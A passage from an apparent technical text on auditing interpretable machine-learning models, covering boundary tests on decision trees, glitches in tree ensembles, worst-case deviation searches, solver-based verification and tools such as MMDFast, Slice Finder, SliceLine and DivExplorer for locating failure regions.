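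Suppose a guideline sets high risk at 160 or above, but the toy tree classifies patients as high risk only above 160. Tests at 159 and 161 pass, and only a test at exactly 160 exposes the difference. This can matter a great deal if nurses round readings to the nearest ten, because many readings will then be exactly 160. Similarly, if the records hold whole numbers but a new monitor sends 160.4, the tree will classify a patient as high risk who would have been low risk in the records. A change of units causes a much larger error. Since 160 millimetres of mercury is about 21 kilopascals, the tree would classify every patient as low risk if a device reported in kilopascals.

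A tree's splits already list the values to test. Each test must also set the other features so that the patient reaches the split and crossing it changes the class:

| Split | Other feature | Test values | Tree's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure at 160 | Age 40 | 159, 160, 161 | Low, low, high |
| Pressure at 130 | Age 70 | 129, 130, 131 | Low, low, high |
| Age at 55 | Pressure 145 | 54, 55, 56 | Low, high, high |

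If the pressure were 120 instead of 145, all three age tests would return "low risk" and reveal nothing about the split. *DSpec2Test* (2026) describes a similar approach in a tool that generates tests from a program's written specification. The tool fixes one variable at a boundary value and leaves the others free, so that it does not require impossible combinations of values.

The table shows the tree's answers, but a doctor or a guideline still has to supply the correct ones. The table also can't show a boundary that the tree lacks. The toy tree has no split at a blood pressure of 90, so none of these nine tests comes near the elderly patients with low blood pressure whom the tree misclassifies. Testers therefore need thresholds from medical guidelines as well as from the tree.

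Silveira, Durelli and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Test Data Selection by Leveraging Decision Tree Structures*, show why ordinary test data are a poor substitute. They fitted trees to 16 public datasets, made small changes to the trees' rules, and searched the data for a case whose prediction changed. Replacing "at most" with "less than" never changed a prediction, because tree-growing programs usually put thresholds between the observed values. A new patient's reading can still equal a threshold. The toy tree's threshold of 130, for example, is an ordinary reading.

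Silveira and colleagues also generated inputs slightly above or below the thresholds on each path through a tree, and used them to test a different model, which classifies a case by its three nearest training cases. The model's median accuracy across the datasets was 0.91 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.52 on the boundary tests. They take the drop as a sign of better tests, but some of the apparent errors may come from doubtful labels, because the generated inputs have no recorded outcomes. On data about forged banknotes, the model was right about every real case chosen to reach the tree's leaves, but about only 48% of the versions shifted to the thresholds, which is no better than guessing. On two datasets, it did better on the boundary tests than in cross-validation.

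When a tree has too many thresholds to check by hand, a program can search for boundary points. *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (Dobslaw, de Oliveira Neto and Feldt, 2020) proposed such searches for ordinary software, and Dobslaw and Feldt later adapted them to classifiers. Their program starts with two training cases from different classes and moves them towards each other until they differ on each feature by no more than a thousandth of its range, while the model still classifies them differently. To avoid collecting many pairs from the same place, it keeps those that are far from their neighbours. In tests on trees of depth seven for seven datasets, this spread the pairs more widely and evenly along the boundary.

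A person then has to judge whether the boundary is in the right place, and Dobslaw and Feldt haven't yet tested how well people do this. They suggest looking especially closely at boundary points far from any training data. Adversarial and counterfactual methods start from known cases, so rarely reach those areas.

### Glitches

A doctor would expect at most one change of class as blood pressure rises from 129 to 133. If the prediction goes from high risk to low and back again, something is probably wrong. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, call such a swing a glitch. It consists of three inputs x⁻, x and x⁺ that differ only in one feature, with x in the middle, where the output at x is either lower than at both neighbours or higher than at both. Its magnitude is the smaller of the two jumps divided by the distance between the outer points:

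min(|f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)|) / (x⁺ − x⁻)

If the predicted risk is 0.7 at a pressure of 130, 0.3 at 131 and 0.6 at 132, the jumps are 0.4 and 0.3, and the magnitude is 0.3/2 = 0.15 per unit of pressure.

A linear model has no glitches, because its score only rises or only falls with each feature. In an additive model without pair terms, every glitch in the score is a dip or peak in one of the curves, such as the drop at 332 in the intensive-care data, so a reader can see it in the plots. In a small tree, a glitch appears as a thin leaf between two leaves with the other label. Chandra and colleagues state that a glitch requires thresholds in two different trees, but their proof needs only two thresholds, which a single tree can have if it splits twice on blood pressure.

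Glitches are hard to see in a sum of many trees. Chandra and colleagues examined 15 such models, with 4 to 1,000 trees each, and found glitches in all of them. In the smallest model, one of the eight features had a glitch above the minimum magnitude the researchers set, while in three others every feature did.

Glitches were less common near real cases. The researchers also searched small neighbourhoods around sampled test cases in ten of the models and found 177 glitches, with none in three of the models. The same neighbourhoods contained 5,440 cases where a small change to the input changed the class. In about 80% of these (4,335), the training data already included two nearby cases with different labels, so a boundary was to be expected there. That share varied by model, from almost all to none.

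Chandra and colleagues search for the largest glitch by translating the trees into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Each test in a tree gets a yes-or-no variable, and other variables record which leaf is active. Constraints keep the answers consistent, so that a pressure below 130 is also below 160, and ensure that each tree uses exactly one leaf. The program holds three copies of these variables and constraints, one for each point of the glitch. Further constraints make the points differ in only one feature and make the output swing back. A standard solver maximises the glitch's magnitude. For five of the 15 models, the solver reached the 5,000-second time limit before proving that it had found the largest glitch.

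No method is likely to be fast on every model. Chandra and colleagues prove that deciding whether a glitch above a given magnitude exists is NP-complete, even when no tree is more than four tests deep. They show how to turn any logic puzzle of a notoriously hard type into a set of trees, with a pair of trees for each condition. The sum of the trees has a large enough glitch only if some assignment satisfies every condition.

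Proving that a particular model has no glitches in one feature can still be easy. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) studies models that predict whether an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways. Such a model adds up the outputs of its trees, so if no tree's output falls as the shaking gets stronger, the total doesn't either. A solver checked each of 100 trees in under a second, whereas a direct check of the whole model took 480 seconds. A tree that fails the check doesn't prove that the model has a glitch, because the total can rise steadily even if some trees' outputs don't.

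A reader can call a glitch an error only if they know something about the true relationship, such as that risk never falls as the feature rises. Otherwise, the swing might be real. Chandra and colleagues found some glitches where the training labels also switched back and forth. They suspect that most glitches come from a lack of data, but haven't tested this.

Their medical example is a model that predicts breast cancer. As a measure of dents in the cell outlines rises from 0.0507 to 0.0526 and then 0.0539, the predicted chance of cancer goes from 80% to 29% and back to 71%. Three oncologists confirmed that this was an anomaly. However, the other values at that point include a standard error of −0.6 and an average cell area larger than the area given for the largest cells, so no real patient could have them. The swing is still a fault in the model, but a hospital would do better to restrict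 the search to possible patients, which the method allows.

### Abstaining near the boundary

A hospital can leave borderline cases to a doctor. If a referral is as bad as c errors, referring a patient is better than classifying them when min(r, 1 − r) is greater than c, where r is the patient's true risk. With c = 0.2, this means a risk between 20% and 80%. The hospital has only the model's estimate of r, so it refers patients in a band around the model's boundary. This helps if the doctor has information that the model lacks.

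Suppose a model has the right boundary at a pressure of 150 and the right risks everywhere except below 90, where it predicts almost no risk but most patients have an event. With invented numbers for 1,000 patients:

| Patients | Number | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 units of the boundary | 200 | 76 |
| 10 to 30 units away | 300 | 40 |
| More than 30 units away, pressure 90 or over | 480 | 7 |
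| Pressure below 90 | 20 | 16 |

Without referrals, the error rate is 13.9%. Referring the 200 patients closest to the boundary reduces it to 7.9% among the rest. Extending the band to 30 units reduces it to 4.6%, but the doctor then sees half of all patients, and 16 of the 23 remaining errors are in the group with very low pressure. The model gives someone with a pressure of 85 a risk of about 0.15%, so no reasonable band would include them. Nor would it include the pneumonia patients with asthma, if the model confidently rates them as safe.

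For a tree, a patient's distance from the decision boundary is a poor guide to whether to refer them. In the toy tree's largest high-risk leaf, 36% of the predictions were false alarms. An 80-year-old with a pressure of 190 is at least 30 units from any low-risk leaf but has the same estimated risk as a 56-year-old at 131. Referring everyone in the leaf would catch those errors, but it would require 175 referrals per 1,000 patients.

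Catching confident errors requires a separate rule. In the example with 1,000 patients, referring everyone with blood pressure below 90 would catch 16 errors with only 20 referrals, but whoever writes the rule must already know that low blood pressure is dangerous.

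## Searching the whole input space for the worst case

A computer can look for failure regions that nobody has thought of, as long as it has something to compare the model with, such as a trusted older model or a written requirement. If the model is transparent, the search can cover every possible input, including combinations of values that no patient in the records has had.

### The largest gap from a trusted model

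Wei and colleagues set up the search with a model f to assess, a reference model f₀ that experts accept as safe or sensible, a measure D of how far apart two predictions are, and a certification set C. The certification set contains all the inputs over which they want the worst case, including improbable but possible ones. The maximum deviation is

max over x in C of D(f(x), f₀(x))

The location of the largest gap between two models' predictions matters as much as its size. The search compares probabilities or scores instead of class labels, because labels can only agree or disagree. With labels, a gap between 49% and 51% would count as much as one between 1% and 99%.

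The reference model might be a bank's established credit score or a decision tree that a chip factory's engineers have checked. A company that updates a medical device may have to show regulators that the new version behaves much like the approved one, which then serves as the reference.

If both models are trees, the gap between them is constant wherever a leaf of f overlaps a leaf of f₀, so a program has to compare only the pairs of leaves that overlap. Suppose there is one feature, which runs from 0 to 10. Model f predicts 0.1 below 3, 0.5 from 3 to 7, and 0.9 from 7 upwards. The reference predicts 0.2 below 8 and 0.8 from 8 upwards. Three leaves and two leaves make six pairs, but two of the pairs have no inputs in common. The other four are:

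| Inputs | f | f₀ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 to 7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 8 to 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The largest gap is 0.7, for inputs from 7 to 8. Four comparisons settle the question for every number between 0 and 10.

Testing on a sample gives no such guarantee. Twenty random inputs would all miss the stretch from 7 to 8 about 12% of the time. A sample is even more likely to miss such a region when there are more features. A box that spans a tenth of the range of each of four features fills 1/10,000 of the input space, and 10,000 random inputs would all miss it about 37% of the time. Comparing leaves takes the same effort however small the overlap is, and two trees with 100 leaves each have at most 10,000 pairs to check.

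### Maximising one feature at a time

An additive model can have too many predictions to list, but its structure still allows an exact search. If each feature can take any value in its range regardless of the others, the highest possible score is the sum of the highest points of its feature curves, and the lowest is the sum of their lowest points.

Let f be the toy additive model from the first section, with its score treated as log-odds. Let f₀ be the toy tree, predicting for each leaf the share of its training patients who had an event. In the leaf for patients aged 55 or over with a pressure up to 130, that share is 12%. Within this leaf, the age term 0.04 × age is highest at 95, where it contributes 3.8. The pressure term 0.001 × (pressure − 120)² is highest at 60, where it contributes 3.6. After subtracting the constant of 3.6, the highest score is 3.8, which is a risk of 98%. The lowest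 score is −1.4, at age 55 and a pressure of 120, which is a risk of 20%. The largest gap from the tree's 12% is therefore 86 percentage points. The same steps for every leaf give:

| Leaf | Tree's risk | Additive model's lowest risk | Additive model's highest risk | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 55, pressure up to 160 | 4% | 6% | 90% | 86 points |
| Under 55, pressure over 160 | 100% | 23% | 99% | 77 points |
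| 55 or over, pressure up to 130 | 12% | 20% | 98% | 86 points |
| 55 or over, pressure over 130 | 64% | 21% | 99.9% | 43 points |

Both of the 86-point gaps occur at a pressure of 60. The search therefore points to patients with very low pressure, and none of the boundary tests on the tree's own thresholds came near them. It doesn't show which model is wrong about these patients, though in this example it is the reference model.

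The shortcut depends on several assumptions, which Wei and colleagues spell out:

- The function that turns the score into a prediction must be increasing, so that the highest score gives the highest prediction.
- The deviation must be zero when two predictions agree, and must never shrink as they move apart. The largest gap from a fixed value then occurs at either the highest or the lowest score.
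- The reference must be constant over the region, which is why the calculation goes leaf by leaf.
- The region must be a box, so that each feature can vary independently.

The same method works if the reference is also additive, because the difference between the two scores is then a sum of curves. This requires D to depend only on that difference, so for two logistic regressions D must measure the gap in log-odds, not probabilities.

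Maximizing each feature's curve separately does not work when the model has terms for pairs of features, because the best value of one feature then depends on the value of another. Wei and colleagues fitted their additive models without such terms. A region that is not a box causes a similar problem. If body weight and waist size rise together, the values at which their two curves peak may not occur together in any real patient, and the sum of the peaks is then only an upper limit on the score.

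If neither model is interpretable, a program can only try inputs and keep the largest gap it finds between their outputs. Wei and colleagues bound how far this gap can fall below the true maximum. Even if the gap changes at a limited rate within each of a few known pieces of the input space, the bound shrinks only in proportion to q^(−1/(d+2)), where q is the number of inputs tried and d is the number of features. With ten features, halving the bound takes 2¹², or 4,096, times as many inputs.

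### Choosing the certification set

The worst case depends on which inputs the search covers. Wei and colleagues want the certification set to be based on what is possible, not on what is likely. For example, a body temperature of 27°C is very rare but does happen. The temperature model described earlier would give such a patient a risk of about 3 in 100 million, but a search limited to temperatures from 36 to 41°C would miss this prediction.

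In their experiments, Wei and colleagues build the certification set by putting a box around each test case. A radius r lets every numerical feature move by up to r standard deviations. A category such as occupation stays fixed until r reaches 1, because the program codes each category as a 0 or a 1. On mortgage application data, they found that logistic regressions and additive models deviated further from the reference once r was above zero, so the test cases alone had understated the worst case. The deviation jumped at r = 1, when the categories became free to change. For single trees and random forests on the same data, the deviation didn't change with r.

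A large certification set also includes impossible inputs. On census data, some of the worst cases combined features that can't occur together, such as a female husband, although these features contributed little to the gap. Boxes can't exclude such combinations, so the maximum deviation may be larger than it would be for any real person.

In *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) look for realistic failures by steering their search towards examples close to the training data. An expert can judge such examples more easily, but the search is less likely to find something like the patient at 27°C.

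### What the search found in two datasets

Wei and colleagues applied their method to the census data, where the models predict high income, and to 2018 American mortgage applications, where they predict approval. In both cases the reference was a tree with eight leaves and the new model was an explainable boosting machine.

On the census data, as the radius grew, the worst case settled on people with capital losses between $1,598 and $1,759. The boosting machine's curve for capital losses is oddly low in that range, which looks wrong because people who report capital losses to offset their gains usually have high incomes. The search found this dip automatically and showed that capital losses contributed more to the largest gap than any other feature, though someone plotting the curves might also have noticed the dip. Wei and colleagues call it a possible artefact and did not trace its cause.

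On the mortgage data, the boosting machine's prediction of approval exceeded the tree's by the most for applicants with debt-to-income ratios above 52% who had asked for a preapproval, an early indication of whether the bank will lend. The tree gives applicants with this much debt a low chance of approval, while the boosting machine gives a preapproval request a large weight in the applicant's favour. Wei and colleagues suggest that an expert might agree with the tree.

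The boosting machine's predictions fell furthest below the tree's in a leaf where the tree gives every applicant a 65% chance. The applicants with the largest gaps had incomes of at most $28,500 and wanted to borrow at least the full value of the home. Once the radius reached 0.4, their debt-to-income ratios were also at the leaf's upper limit of 52%. Here an expert might prefer the boosting machine, because it separates weak applications from stronger ones that the tree scores the same. The deviation would then be a reason to improve the reference model.

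A large deviation can reflect a problem with either model, so Wei and colleagues treat it as a reason to investigate, not as a verdict. They also think that choosing models by minimising deviation would be too simplistic. For the mortgage cases, they suggest what an expert might decide but do not report asking one. A small deviation doesn't prove that a model is safe either, since the two models may share a fault. Wei and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately choose a reference model that hides the other model's problems.

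The deviation can still help a developer decide when to stop making a model more complex. On the census data, Wei and colleagues found that added complexity at first improved accuracy, while the maximum deviation rose moderately or not at all. In more complex models, accuracy stalled while the deviation kept rising, so the extra complexity only made predictions more extreme.

### Checking a written requirement

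A written requirement can replace the reference model. To check that a model never predicts sliding ground where the groundwater is deep, a program searches for a counterexample, which is a site with deep groundwater where the model does predict sliding. A person can examine any counterexample the program finds. If the program proves that none exists, the requirement holds over the whole certification set. General-purpose solvers such as Z3 can do this search exactly for trees, because the conditions for each leaf are simple inequalities.

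*Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* gives an example of a model with two trees, which predicts sliding if their outputs add up to more than zero. The model must never predict sliding where groundwater is more than 5 metres deep. At these sites, one tree returns −0.1 or 0.05, depending on how strong the shaking is. The other returns 0.2 within a kilometre of a free face, such as a river bank, and −0.3 further away. The total is therefore 0.1 or 0.25 within a kilometre and negative beyond that, so the model violates the requirement at every site with deep groundwater within a kilometre of a free face, however weak the shaking.

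The study then checked a model of 100 trees, fitted to sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. The model was 82.5% accurate on held-out sites but violated all four of the study's requirements, and the solver found each violation within a second. For the groundwater requirement, it returned a site with groundwater at 5.001 metres and a predicted sliding probability of 52%. This violation is small, but a solver can return any counterexample, not necessarily the worst. At another input, with groundwater at 5.65 metres, the model predicts sliding with a probability of 91%.

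An explainable boosting machine with no constraints was 80.1% accurate but violated every requirement. Repairing it by forcing all four features to act in the expected direction satisfied three requirements but lowered accuracy to 67.2%. The groundwater requirement still failed narrowly, with a probability of 50.3% at 5.003 metres, because constraining the direction of the features' curves doesn't limit how high their sum can go.

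Accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points just from requiring that stronger shaking never lower the predicted risk. The test sites came from the same earthquake as the training sites, so the pattern that the constraint removed was probably real in these data. Shaking strength may have been a proxy for soil type or location, which weren't among the model's inputs. If so, the constrained model could still be better for the next earthquake, but these data can't show whether it would be.

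A solver can also check a long series of decisions. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, by trial and error. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, trained neural network policies and then fitted decision trees to imitate them. One tree, with 31 nodes, played perfectly in tests on a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which the game ends if the paddle at the bottom of the screen misses a bouncing ball.

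Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that the decision tree controlling the paddle would never lose. Since a game can go on forever, they checked that whenever the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, it returns there within 40 steps. If this is true, the game never ends. Within each leaf of the tree, and between bounces, the ball and paddle move according to linear equations, so the claim becomes a set of linear inequalities that Z3 can check.

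Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. Bastani and colleagues examined this case and found a region where the tree chose a clearly bad move, so they added a test at the top of the tree to choose a safer move there. Lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9, without changing the tree, also solved the problem. After each repair, Z3 proved that no counterexamples remained, and every check took less than five seconds.

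The original neural network did not fail in this case, so the imitation had introduced the fault. Bastani and colleagues say they can't know whether the network has other faults. The proof relies on an exact description of how the ball moves. They had no such description for the real Atari game, so they checked only how much the game's state could change before the tree chose a different move.

### Sums of many trees

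Random forests and boosted models average or add up the outputs of many trees. Each tree may be readable, but a prediction depends on which leaf the input reaches in every tree. With 100 trees of 32 leaves each, there are about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ ways to pick one leaf from each tree. Most of these combinations cannot be reached by any input, and the difficulty is finding those that can.

Chen and colleagues turn this into a graph problem. Their graph has a dot for every leaf of every tree, and two dots are joined if the boxes of their leaves overlap. A clique is a set of dots that are all joined to one another. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) explains that each clique with one leaf from every tree corresponds to one possible combination of outputs.

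Checking that every pair of leaves overlaps is enough to show that all of them overlap, because the leaves are boxes. On any one feature, each leaf covers an interval. The interval that starts last overlaps the one that ends first, so the last start comes before the first end, and everything between those two points lies in all the intervals. Applying this to each feature gives a box that all the leaves share. Checking pairs would not be enough for leaves with slanted sides, since three such shapes can overlap in pairs without all sharing a point.

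The model f from the one-feature example is also the sum of two smaller trees. One returns 0.1 below 3 and 0.5 from 3 upwards. The other returns 0 below 7 and 0.4 from 7 upwards. These two trees and the reference tree have six leaves in total, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to pick one leaf from each tree. Only four of these picks are cliques, and they correspond to the rows of the earlier table.

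To find the largest deviation, Wei and colleagues build cliques one leaf at a time. At each step, the program calculates an upper bound on the gap by assuming that every remaining tree contributes its most extreme leaf among those that overlap the leaves already chosen. If this bound is smaller than a gap it has already found, the program abandons the branch. Suppose it has found the gap of 0.7 and turns to the reference leaf from 8 upwards. Only the leaves with values 0.5 and 0.4 overlap that leaf, so the gap there cannot exceed 0.1 and the program moves on.

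If time runs out, the search still returns two limits on the maximum deviation. The largest gap found so far is a lower limit, and it comes with an actual input. The optimistic calculation gives an upper limit. Wei and colleagues stopped their searches after two hours. On the census data, the upper limit fell as they increased the number of trees in a random forest to several hundred, possibly because averaging more trees makes the predictions smoother. But they also report that complete cliques became harder to find in larger forests, and without one, an expert has an upper limit but no input to examine.

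The number of features matters as much as the number of trees. For K trees with up to n leaves each and d features, Chen and colleagues prove that the time needed to check exactly whether small changes can flip a prediction grows no faster than the smaller of

nᴷ and (2Kn)ᵈ

With 100 trees of 32 leaves each, the second expression is about 41 million for two features, which is manageable, but about 10³⁸ for ten. The Christchurch model had only four features, which may be one reason its checks were so quick.

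### How large an ensemble can be checked

Much of the recent work is on whether a model is sensitive to certain features, meaning that changing only those features can turn a confident "yes" into a confident "no". A lender might want to know whether changing only an applicant's sex could ever do this. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, studied this for sums of trees, which they describe as much harder to analyse than single trees. A year later, Varshney and colleagues reported results for models with up to 800 trees of depth 8, each with up to 256 leaves. They speed up the search by improving its translation into a mixed-integer linear program, which researchers also use to find glitches.

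Varshney and colleagues also prove that the sensitivity question is NP-hard even if every tree has only one test. Suppose changing an applicant's sex adds 1 to the score and the lender approves scores above zero. Changing the applicant's sex then changes the decision only if the other features add up to more than −1 but not more than 0. Finding a combination of numbers whose sum falls in a narrow range is a classic hard problem. Finding the largest sum is easy, because a sum of one-test trees is an additive model, which a program can maximise one feature at a time.

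A solver may therefore not finish on another model with 800 trees. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) measured how long it takes to check whether small changes to known cases can alter the prediction. The time grew exponentially with model size and ranged from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, depending largely on the dataset. Boosted models seemed easier to check than random forests.

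Another option is to train models that are easy to check. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) does this by keeping the thresholds of different trees far apart, so that a small change in one feature can affect at most one tree. A program can then find the worst outcome for each tree separately and combine the results, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the model. The restriction caused a limited loss of accuracy. The method helps only with small changes around a given input, because a large change can cross thresholds in many trees. According to *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024), even these restricted models are NP-hard to check for some ways of measuring the size of a change, including straight-line distance.

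A single counterexample doesn't show how common a problem is. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) count the regions where a model is sensitive. The thresholds of all the trees divide the input space into boxes, each with one prediction. They count a box if changing only the chosen features can lead to another box with a sufficiently different prediction. An exact count is usually too slow, so their program splits the problem into parts and estimates the total, allowing for boxes that appear in more than one part. The estimate stays within a chosen margin of error with a chosen probability. They tested the program on 3,194 problems, using ensembles of 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6. These ensembles are much smaller than the largest ones that Varshney and colleagues searched for single counterexamples.

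Naik and colleagues found that the count fell when they used regularisation, which penalises complexity during training. However, every box counts equally, whether it contains thousands of people or none. A model with a low count could therefore be sensitive for more applicants than one with a high count, if its few sensitive boxes contain most applicants and the other model's are mainly combinations that never occur.

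## Mapping failures from recorded mistakes

A hospital that buys a prediction model can run it on patients whose outcomes it knows and record which predictions were wrong. Those records are enough to start looking for failure regions, even if the hospital can't inspect how the model works and has no trusted model to compare it with. The method is the same for a linear model with a few weights as for a large neural network.

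### Fitting a tree to the mistakes

The hospital needs labelled patients whom the model did not train on, because a flexible model may get nearly all of its training cases right. It sets half of these patients aside. For the other half, it marks each prediction as right or wrong, then fits a shallow decision tree that predicts the mark from the patient's features. Unlike a surrogate, which imitates a model's outputs, this error tree describes only the mistakes. Its high-error leaves are candidate failure regions, and the hospital uses the patients it set aside to check whether the error there is still high.

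With invented numbers for 2,000 patients, the result might be:

| Leaf of the error tree | Search half: wrong / patients | Fresh half: wrong / patients |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure below 90, age 70 or over | 28 / 40 (70%) | 25 / 38 (66%) |
| Pressure below 90, age under 70 | 9 / 60 (15%) | 8 / 63 (13%) |
| Pressure 90 or over, age under 28 | 7 / 20 (35%) | 2 / 22 (9%) |
| Pressure 90 or over, age 28 or over | 56 / 880 (6%) | 60 / 877 (7%) |

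The elderly patients with low blood pressure are a failure region in both halves of the data. The young patients looked like one too, but their error rate fell to about the average in fresh data, so the 35% was probably chance. The hospital should read the error rates and ignore the leaves' labels, because a tree that labels each leaf by majority would label the third leaf "right" even if the 35% were real, since most predictions there were right.

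Precision and recall measure how useful a region is. Precision is the share of cases in the region that the model gets wrong, here 66% in the fresh half. Recall is the share of all the model's mistakes that fall in the region, here 25 of 95, or 26%. Most of the other mistakes are spread thinly over the largest leaf, where no short rule separates them from correct predictions.

*Efficient Understanding of Machine Learning Model Mispredictions* (Eberlein, Cito and Grunske, 2025) presents MMDFast, a tool that automates the method. It trains a random forest on the marks to find the three features most closely linked to mistakes, then fits a tree of depth two to those features. It keeps the path with the best balance of precision and recall, removes the cases on that path, and repeats until its rules cover 60% of the mistakes.

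One task is to predict whether programmers' changes to shared Python code will conflict. The tool's rule for finding the model's mistakes flags a change if people edited files in parallel and made more than one commit (saved set of changes), or if they added more than 23 lines. Over 25 runs on this task, the rules had a median precision of 34% and a median recall of 62% on held-out data. Good models for this task are about 95% accurate. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, a rule with the median precision and recall would flag about 9% of changes, and the model's error rate on those changes would be about seven times its average.

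Eberlein and colleagues tested the tool on random forests for 11 data sets with 300 to about 50,000 cases. Median precision, the share of flagged predictions that were wrong, ranged from 20% to 58%. On ten of the data sets, most of the predictions the tool flagged were correct, so its rules are better suited to choosing cases for review than to overturning predictions. Precision also has to be compared with the model's overall error rate. For hotel bookings, the tool flagged those made between about 8 and 228 days ahead, with a precision of 20%. If the model were wrong about 20% of all bookings, that rule would be no better at finding errors than picking bookings at random.

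An earlier version of the method, which searched all the features for rules, took up to 38 minutes per data set. MMDFast took at most about 12 seconds and balanced precision and recall better on ten of the 11 data sets. The slower version had already shown at Facebook that a model that processed crash reports often failed on long reports from iPhones. Engineers then improved the model's features and reduced its errors.

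### Describing when a neural network fails

An error tree for an image model needs features that a person can understand, such as head angle, instead of pixels. A simulator can supply these features. In *Automatic Test Suite Generation for Key-Points Detection DNNs using Many-Objective Search*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) studied a neural network that locates 27 points on a driver's face, so that a car can tell whether the driver is watching the road. Their simulator drew faces at chosen head angles and recorded the true position of each point. They measured the network's error as the distance between the predicted and true positions, relative to the size of the face. IEE, which developed the network, considered errors above 0.05 critical.

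A search program varied the head's three angles and the choice of 3D face to find images with large errors. Ul Haq and colleagues used 3,854 of these images to fit a regression tree (a tree that predicts a number) for each of the 27 points. The trees averaged about 26 nodes. In cross-validation, their predictions of the network's error were off by an average of 0.01. That figure may be too low, because such programs create new images by modifying earlier ones, so near-copies could have ended up in both the training and test data.

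For one point on the mouth of a particular face, the average error was 0.04 when the head's downward tilt was below 18.4 degrees. It rose to 0.71 when the head was tilted further down, leaned sideways by more than 22.3 degrees and turned between 17.1 and 19 degrees to the right. The researchers confirmed that a shadow had caused the error by moving only the light source in a high-error image from this region. The tree's rule couldn't include the shadow because lighting wasn't among the tree's features. The rule describes where the shadow fell in these images, and the network might fail at different head angles if the light were elsewhere.

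The simulated images came from a deliberate search for failures, so they don't show how often the network would fail on the road. They were still useful to IEE, which added more varied faces to its training data and enlarged the network.

### Searching slices that overlap

A tree puts each case in exactly one leaf, so splitting on one failure region can make another harder to find. If the first split is on blood pressure, a problem that affects all diabetics is divided between the two branches and may be too weak to notice in either. An alternative is to search slices, which are subgroups defined by a few conditions, such as "diabetic" or "diabetic and over 70". Slices can overlap, so a diabetic with low blood pressure counts towards both the "diabetic" slice and the "low blood pressure" slice. But there are many more slices to search than leaves. Ten features with five values each give 50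 slices with one condition, 1,125 with two and 15,000 with three.

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, present a tool called Slice Finder that starts with single conditions and adds one at a time. It looks for slices where the model's average loss (a measure of error) is clearly higher than in the rest of the data. To qualify, a slice must pass a significance test and have a large enough effect size:

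effect size = √2 × (loss in slice − loss elsewhere) / √(variance in slice + variance elsewhere)

If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, error rates of 20% inside the slice and 10% outside give an effect size of 0.28, which is small by the usual rule of thumb. Without a minimum effect size, a very large slice could qualify because of a trivial difference. Slice Finder ranks slices with fewer conditions first, then larger slices. It doesn't divide a slice that already qualifies, and it stops when it has found the number of slices the user asked for.

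Chung and colleagues compared this search with an error tree on a random forest that predicted incomes for about 30,000 people in census data. Both methods showed that the model did worse on married people. The slice search also listed husbands and wives separately, which the tree couldn't do because it reported married people as one leaf. The tree's next four slices all came from unmarried people, and two of them contained only seven and five people. In another test, the researchers planted failure regions by flipping half the labels in randomly chosen slices. The slice search recovered these regions more accurately than the tree did.

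The higher loss among married people may only be noise, which slice search can't distinguish from a repairable error.

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that stopping at the first broad slice may hide a narrower one with much larger errors. Their program finds the slices with the highest scores among all those above a minimum size, where n is the number of cases and α sets how much error matters relative to size:

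score = α × (slice error / overall error − 1) − (1 − α) × (n / slice size − 1)

In the search half of the toy example, elderly patients with low pressure make up 40 of 1,000 patients and have an error rate of 70%, compared with 10% overall. The two bracketed terms in the score are therefore 6 and 24. With α = 0.95 the score is 4.5, but with α below 0.8 it is negative and SliceLine would not report the region. The default in the printed algorithm is α = 0.5. No slice can score above zero at that value, because the error ratio can never exceed n / slice size. A user who wants to find small, severe failure regions needs a much higher α.

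SliceLine avoids checking every slice by calculating the best score that a group's subdivisions could have. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 patients have diabetes and the model is wrong about nine of them. Adding conditions can only remove patients, so no subdivision has more than nine errors. In the best case, a slice of 32 patients, the smallest size allowed here, contains all nine errors and scores 0.2 with α = 0.95. If the program already has enough slices with higher scores, it can skip every subdivision of this group without missing any of the best slices.

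Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis (2021), in *Looking for Trouble*, calculate the error rate of every subgroup above a minimum size. Their tool, DivExplorer, reports each subgroup's divergence, which is its error rate minus the overall one. It shortens the search only by skipping subgroups below the minimum size, because adding a condition can raise or lower the error rate.

A search that stops at a broad group can miss large differences within it. In their results for COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending, 8.8% of people who did not reoffend were wrongly marked as likely to do so. The rate was 15.0% for African-American men, and within that group it was 9.7% for those with no prior offences and 26.7% for those with more than three.

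| Method | What it looks for | How it shortens the search | Overlapping regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error tree | Splits that best separate right from wrong | Keeps one split at each node | No |
| Slice Finder | Broad slices with clearly higher loss | Doesn't divide a slice that qualifies | Yes |
| SliceLine | The best combined score for error and size | Skips slices that can't score high enough | Yes |
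| DivExplorer | Every subgroup's difference from the overall rate | Skips subgroups that are too small | Yes |

A complete search can return dozens of versions of the same problem. According to its PyPI page, DivExplorer has an option to drop a subgroup if a broader one has almost the same divergence.

### False alarms among many slices

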